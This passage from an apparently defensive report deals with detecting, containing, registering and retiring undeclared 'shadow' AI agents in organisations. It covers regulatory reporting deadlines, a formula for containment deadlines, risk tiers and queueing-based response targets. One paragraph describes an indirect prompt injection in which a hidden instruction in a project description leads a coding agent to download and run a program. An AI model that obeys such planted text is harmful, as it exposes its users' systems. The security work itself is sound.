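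Stopping an agent suddenly can leave its work half finished. Suppose an undeclared agent takes orders from a web shop, charges the customers and books the deliveries. If an analyst stops it after it has charged customers but before it has booked their deliveries, some customers will have paid for goods that nobody sends. Restarting it from the beginning might charge them twice. Before halting such an agent, the team needs to know which step it has reached and who can finish the work by hand.

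NHIMG acknowledges this trade-off for agents that support production work and says that no universal standard exists. Considering what the agent could do next resolves much of the disagreement. The team can leave an agent running for an hour while it asks questions, with little risk of harm, if the agent can only read a folder of public price lists. If it can send payments or delete records, the team has good reason to freeze it and accept the disruption. For many agents between these extremes, the team can remove permission to change anything but keep read access during the investigation.

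### Registering or retiring the agent

Once the team understands the agent, Sanjana Y offers three outcomes: retire it, keep it running with fewer permissions and closer monitoring, or register it. NHIMG's middle option is stricter because the agent stays offline until its owner has fixed the problems.

When registering the agent in the inventory, the team should also assign it a named owner and grant it only the permissions its task requires. The team should replace the builder's personal keys with credentials that the organisation manages, so that the agent doesn't depend on one employee's account. It should then revoke the old keys, because a forgotten copy of the original script could otherwise keep running beside the approved version.

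Retiring an agent means revoking its credentials, removing its software and scheduled jobs, and checking whether other agents relied on it. Some dependencies appear only later, for example when a quarterly report fails to arrive. For an agent with no known owner, it is safer to cut off its access but keep a copy of its script and settings for at least one full business cycle.

Nelson and colleagues also advise looking for signs of the same incident on other machines. The clerk may have sent her script to two colleagues, who run it under their own accounts. After the longest revocation delay has passed, the team should check the logs again for the agent's credentials. A successful login then means the team missed a key, a grant or a copy of the agent.

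## How response deadlines are set

A response deadline has a starting event, a finishing event and a number of hours allowed between them. An organisation needs three kinds of deadline for shadow agents: how often to search for them, how quickly to investigate and contain any it finds, and how soon to notify the authorities if one causes a reportable incident. Governments have written rules for searching and reporting, but each organisation largely has to set its own deadline for containment.

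### How often to search

The closest thing to an official search interval is in *BOD 23-01*, a directive from the US agency CISA that civilian federal agencies must follow. Since April 2023 it has required them to search their networks for connected machines every seven days and to start checking those machines for known security flaws every 14 days. If CISA requests an extra search, an agency must be able to begin it within 72 hours and hand over whatever results it has within seven days of the request.

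BOD 23-01 is probably still in force in December 2026. When CISA (2026) announced a new patching directive in June, it named two older directives that the new one combines and improves, and BOD 23-01 was not one of them.

An agency could comply fully with the directive and still miss most shadow agents, because the weekly search looks for machines. It would find a forgotten server set up to run an agent, but it would miss an agent on a laptop the agency already knows about. CISA (2022) confirms in its guidance that the directive does not cover software management, containers or supplier-hosted services. The 14-day check records applications, so it might pick up a named product such as Claude Desktop, but the directive does not require anyone to compare those applications with a register of agents.

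A full check of a large network can take longer than 14 days, so CISA's directive requires agencies only to start a new check every 14 days. They then have three days to submit whatever the previous check found. An agency could comply without ever completing a check, so an organisation that copies this rule should also track what share of its machines each check reached.

### When the reporting clocks start

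If a shadow agent leaks personal data or disrupts a service, the organisation may have to tell a regulator. At least four sets of rules could apply. NIS2 is the EU's cyber security directive for important sectors such as energy and health, and DORA is its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. The table gives the reporting deadlines in NIS2, DORA and the US securities rule as first adopted.

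| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification |
| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| US securities rule of 2023, for listed companies | Deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days |

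The GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), companies would have 96 hours to report, and would only have to report breaches likely to create a high risk for the people whose data is involved. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come. The 72-hour limit applies until a final text takes effect.

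One incident can trigger several of these deadlines at different times. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists NIS2, the GDPR and DORA among the laws that currently require companies to report incidents, and the Omnibus would let companies file those reports in one place. Suppose an undeclared agent at a listed bank emails customer files to the wrong people. The GDPR deadline runs from when the bank becomes aware that personal data has leaked, the DORA deadline from when its staff classify the incident as major, and the US deadline from when the bank decides that the leak is material.

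Discovering an agent does not by itself start any of these clocks. An agent that sends payment reminders may break company policy, but the organisation normally has nothing to report unless the investigation finds, for example, that the agent disclosed or deleted personal data without authorisation. The reporting clock may therefore start partway through an investigation, or after containment is complete.

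Organisations need a containment deadline as well as a reporting deadline. A company could send its regulator an accurate and timely report 71 hours after learning of a leak, while the agent was still copying records. At 2,000 records an hour, the agent would have copied another 142,000 by then. A team that stops an agent within ten minutes may still have to report what the agent did in that time.

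### Published targets for containment

No official standard, including the Five Eyes and NIST guidance, appears to set a number of hours for containing an undeclared agent.

In JumpCloud's guide, Sanjana Y suggests retiring an agent with no known owner after 48 hours. Sanjana Y also recommends a formal review within 30 days of narrowing an agent's permissions, and a reassessment of registered agents every quarter.

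The guide allows 48 hours to find an agent's owner but gives no calculation or data to support that number. The deadline doesn't restrict what the agent can do in the meantime, and it is the same for an agent that reads public price lists as for one that can make payments. The 48 hours include weekends, so a team could retire an agent it found on Friday evening before the builder reads her email on Monday. An organisation that adopts the rule would do better to allow two working days, and to suspend the agent's access before looking for the owner if the agent could do serious damage.

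NHIMG suggests which discoveries to treat as urgent but does not set deadlines in hours. It recommends a response closer to incident containment than to routine account clean-up if an agent can create follow-on tasks, call outside services or remember information between sessions. Most agents can do at least one of these things, so the test is better at separating agents from forgotten accounts than at telling agents apart.

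The closest official deadlines are for fixing software flaws. CISA's June directive gives civilian agencies between 3 and 60 days to fix a flaw, depending on the risk. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's account on Inside Privacy, also describes the accompanying guidance for the most urgent cases. The clock starts when CISA adds a flaw to its public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Within 2 hours, the agency should work out whether the case is urgent and which systems it affects. Between 2 and 24 hours, it should save evidence that would vanish if a machine lost power, and then apply critical patches. It should begin containment between 6 and 24 hours and have a report ready by 72 hours on whether anyone got in.

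These hours don't transfer directly to shadow agents. The deadline for a flaw in CISA's catalogue runs from the same moment for every agency, whether or not the agency has noticed, but an organisation can only time its response to a shadow agent from when it notices the agent. The team also still has to learn what the agent does, whereas it would already know what was wrong with a catalogued flaw. The order of the steps is more useful. The team saves evidence before containing anything, and starts containment before finishing the analysis.

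### From a tolerated loss to a deadline

An organisation can calculate a deadline from the most damage it is willing to accept. For example, if an agent could copy 2,000 customer records an hour and the organisation could tolerate losing 10,000, the agent would reach that limit five hours after it started copying.

The staff do not get all five hours. If the detector scans once an hour, the agent may copy records for up to an hour before anyone can notice. After the team revokes its access, a one-hour token may keep working for another hour. That leaves three hours to read the alert, investigate, get permission and revoke the access. In general:

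h = B/r − s − v

Here h is the time left for staff to act, B is the tolerated loss, r is the loss per hour, s is the longest time before a search notices the agent, and v is the longest time a revoked credential keeps working. Containment is complete only when the agent can no longer act, so the containment target includes v. In this example, the target is four hours from detection, and staff must revoke the access within the first three.

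| Situation | Hours until the loss limit | Search | Revocation | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Revoked credentials stop working within 15 minutes | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Search once a week | 5 | 168 | 1 | None |
| Hourly scans often miss the agent | 5 | 7 | 1 | None |
| Same agent, but the database allows only 500 records an hour | 20 | 7 | 1 | 12 |

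With a weekly search, the interval in CISA's directive, the agent could copy 336,000 records before anyone noticed. The fourth row uses the intermittent agent that Canale and Soulis tested. Detecting it with 95% probability took seven hourly scans, by which time it could have copied 14,000 records, so the deadline would have passed before the alert. Limiting how fast any one account can read the database would help much more than a faster analyst, and would also slow agents that nobody has found.

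Some damage happens too quickly for any response to prevent it. An agent with permission to delete a customer database can do so with one command, so the organisation has to withhold that permission or require a person's approval. At the other extreme, an agent that can reach only 8,000 records cannot exceed a limit of 10,000, however long it runs.

The deadline depends heavily on how much loss the company will tolerate, which is a business judgement. If the company could accept losing 20,000 records, the staff would have eight hours instead of three. The department that holds the data probably knows better than the security team what a lost record would cost.

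The calculation also assumes that the agent copies records at full speed, which most shadow agents never do. An alternative is to use expected loss. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines a measure of the money an organisation should expect to lose over a fixed period if someone attacks its agent. It also recommends reporting the worst case and variants of the measure, such as dollars lost per hour under stress.

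Using an expected rate instead of a worst-case rate can make the deadline much longer. If one agent in 100 would copy 2,000 records an hour and the rest would copy none, the expected rate is 20 an hour, and an agent at that rate would reach the limit in 500 hours. But the one agent that does copy records could copy a million in that time. An expected rate is reasonable for small losses that the company can absorb repeatedly, but the worst-case rate is safer for a loss it could bear only once.

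### How fast attackers move

If an attacker gains control of a shadow agent, the attacker decides how fast it works. The available figures on attackers' speed mostly concern software flaws. According to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*, attackers used 28.3% of flaws with a public exploit (a ready-made method of attack) within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells patching software, so it benefits from a sense of urgency, and its figure doesn't measure how many vulnerable machines were attacked. Still, 24 hours is much less than the three days that CISA allows for the most dangerous flaws, and CISA warns that AI may make attackers even faster.

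Shadow agents stay exposed to known flaws for longer than approved software, because the security team can't patch software it doesn't know about. Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw in an undeclared agent's framework the day it becomes public, but the response deadline is counted only from when the team notices the agent.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July gives a rough idea of how fast autonomous agents work. The company recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The agents were probably much faster at times. This average cannot serve as r in the formula, because one action may copy a single record or a whole table. The speed at which the database can deliver records is a better basis for r.

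Detection can take far longer than the hour in the example. It took Hugging Face at most two and a half days. With a delay that long, an agent copying about 167 records an hour would reach 10,000, even if the team stopped it as soon as they noticed it. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's tests took 12 weeks or more to detect. Shorter response targets cannot make up for delays that long.

### Tiers by what the agent can reach

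A single deadline for all agents would be too long for an agent that can make payments and would waste staff time on one that compares prices. CISA faced the same problem with software flaws, and its June directive now sets deadlines by risk instead of treating all flaws equally (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The deadline depends on whether the public can reach the affected system, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control.

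A security team could ask four similar questions about an agent:

- Can outsiders put text in front of it, for example by sending an email?
- Is there any sign that it is already causing harm, or that someone else is using its credentials?
- Does it act without a person's approval?
- Can it only read, or can it also send, pay, change and delete?

Text from outsiders matters because of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a popular software project. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's description for any AI to download and run a certain program. The model may treat this as part of its own instructions and pass the command to its shell. An agent that reads only the company's own price list is much harder to attack this way.

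The table shows how the answers could lead to deadlines. Only the three-hour figure comes from the calculation above. The other times are examples that an organisation would replace with its own.

| What the agent can do | Example | Time to revoke or narrow access | Time to finish investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceed the tolerated loss in one action, or there are signs of misuse | An agent that can make payments | At once, automatically | Same day |
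| Read or send confidential records in bulk | The clerk's invoice agent, with all her rights | 3 hours | 2 working days |
| Change a few files that the owner can restore | A script confined to one analyst's folder | 2 working days | 1 week |
| Read only public or low-value information | An agent that compares competitors' prices | No deadline | 30 days |

The tier should depend on what the agent could do, whatever its builder intended. The clerk's agent only sends reminders, but it belongs in the second row because it shares her access rights. This also speeds up the first decision, because the analyst can look up an account's permissions in the identity provider within minutes, while finding out the agent's purpose may take a day.

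A team can also move an agent to a slower tier by reducing its access. Similarly, under CISA's directive, an agency that takes a vulnerable system off the internet may get more time to fix it. If the team limits the invoice agent to its one folder and mailbox within three hours, the rest of the investigation is less urgent. The change counts only once it takes effect, which can take up to a day.

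### Whether the staff can keep up

A three-hour target is of little use if nobody reads the alert until the next morning. Suppose one analyst handles every alert. On average, six arrive each working day and she can finish eight, so she is busy 75% of the time.

The simplest model from queueing theory assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies widely around the average, and that the analyst takes them in order of arrival. If λ cases arrive per day and she can finish μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is:

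W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(8 − 6) = 0.5 working days

In an eight-hour day, that is four hours. The share of cases that take longer than t days is e^(−(μ − λ)t), which falls to 5% at t = ln 20 / 2, or about 1.5 working days (12 hours). The team could therefore report an average of four hours every month while one agent in 20 was still running a day and a half after the alert. A target should state a percentile, such as 95% of cases within a certain time. Dehghantanha likewise recommends reporting the median and the slowest percentiles of containment times.

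| Cases arriving per day (capacity 8) | Share of time busy | Average time | Slowest 5% take more than | Finished within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 hours | 6 hours | 78% |
| 6 | 75% | 4 hours | 12 hours | 53% |
| 7 | 88% | 8 hours | 24 hours | 31% |
| 7.5 | 94% | 16 hours | 48 hours | 17% |

At six cases a day, the analyst misses the three-hour target almost half the time. To finish 95% of cases within three hours, she would need the capacity to handle about 14 a day. She would then be idle more than half the time, which few managers would pay for.

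Sorting cases by urgency is cheaper. If one of the six daily cases is urgent and the analyst interrupts other work to handle it, about 93% of urgent cases finish within three hours. The other five take an average of 4.6 hours instead of four. Reducing false alerts also helps. At the 31% precision in the earlier base-rate example, fewer than two of the six daily cases would be real agents. Removing two false alerts a day moves the team to the first row of the table, which halves both the average time and the time for the slowest cases.

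Real waits may be shorter than the model's estimates if handling times vary less than assumed. But they could be longer when a new discovery tool is first used. If it produces 100 alerts on its first day, an analyst with room for only two extra cases a day would need about 50 working days to clear them, so it makes sense to treat the first search as a separate project with its own staff.

The table also counts only working hours, but agents keep running outside them. If an analyst leaves an alert unread at 17:00 on Friday and returns at 9:00 on Monday, the agent in the example could copy 128,000 records in those 64 hours. For the two fastest tiers, the organisation needs either somebody on call or a system that suspends the agent's credentials automatically.

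### Whether imposed deadlines speed up the work

Setting a response time target assumes that people act sooner when they have a deadline. Evidence from US government orders is discouraging but not conclusive. In December 2024, CISA ordered 102 civilian agencies to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud software by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of them (86%) had not applied all the mandatory settings, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, 78 still had not. The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved", although by these figures the number of compliant agencies had risen from 14 to 24.

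The audit counts an agency that missed one setting the same as an agency that ignored the order, so it may hide a lot of partial progress. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agencies would have taken even longer without the deadline.

The inspector general blamed the result on CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. An earlier CISA directive on patching had the same weakness. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, that directive set deadlines and required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late.

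Tenable, which sells software for finding security flaws, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report as finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. This is weak evidence about whether deadlines work, because CISA's deadlines do not bind most private companies and the decline could be due to a larger number of flaws.

No study appears to have measured how deadlines affect the handling of shadow agents. A large organisation could find out by introducing its targets in randomly chosen departments first and comparing how long agents keep their access there and in the remaining departments. It should also compare how many cases the team later has to reopen, in case analysts are faster only because they are less thorough.

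The federal experience suggests deciding in advance what happens when time runs out. An organisation could have its systems automatically suspend an agent's credentials at the deadline unless a named manager extends the deadline in writing. JumpCloud's 48-hour rule similarly makes retiring the agent the default. An overdue case then leads to action instead of another entry in a monthly report. Automatic suspension could interrupt a process the business depends on, so the manager needs a warning some hours before.

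### Objections to response targets

One objection is that deadlines encourage people to close cases too early. An analyst with ten minutes left can stop the agent's process, mark the case as contained and overlook a token that still works. This can happen even without a deadline, as it did in March when Context.ai overlooked the tokens its intruder had probably taken.

A stricter finishing event reduces this problem. The team could count an agent as contained only after the final log check finds no further use of its credentials. It could also set separate deadlines for containment and investigation, as in the table of tiers, so that an analyst who has cut off an agent in time has no reason to rush the investigation. The team could track reopened cases to see whether analysts are still closing them too soon.

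A more serious objection to response time targets is that they leave out undetected agents, because the time is counted from detection. A team can therefore improve its response times by detecting fewer agents. If it switches off a detection rule that produces many alerts, the queue shrinks and the team closes the remaining cases sooner, but more agents run unnoticed.

Dehghantanha avoids part of this problem by measuring time to contain from the start of the incident. By that definition, the agent in the first section took 54 hours to contain, not six. The start is often unknown for a real shadow agent, but the date of an OAuth grant or an installation gives a reasonable estimate. In a drill, the start is known exactly. Dehghantanha suggests regular "fire-drills" with safe but detectable incidents, such as prompting an agent into an endless loop and timing how quickly an automatic switch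 stops it. For shadow agents, a team could plant a harmless undeclared agent without telling the analysts. Any planted agent that nobody finds then counts as a failure instead of being left out of the figures.

Averages can mislead even when every case is on record. Suppose a team handles ten urgent cases in one quarter, at an average of six hours each, and ten routine ones at two hours each. The overall average is four hours. In the next quarter, ten urgent cases take eight hours each, but the team also closes 90 routine ones at two hours each, so the overall average falls to 2.6 hours even though urgent cases took longer. Cases that are still open also distort the average, because they have no finishing time and can't be counted.

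A better measure is the share of cases in each tier that the team contained within the target, counting every overdue open case as a miss. This measure doesn't require finishing times for open cases, and separating the tiers prevents quick routine work from hiding slow urgent work. It is still uncertain when there are few cases. If a team contains all 20 of its urgent cases in a year on time, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, by the same 95% calculation used for the detector tests. Drills can provide more cases, although people may respond faster if they suspect that an alert is a drill.
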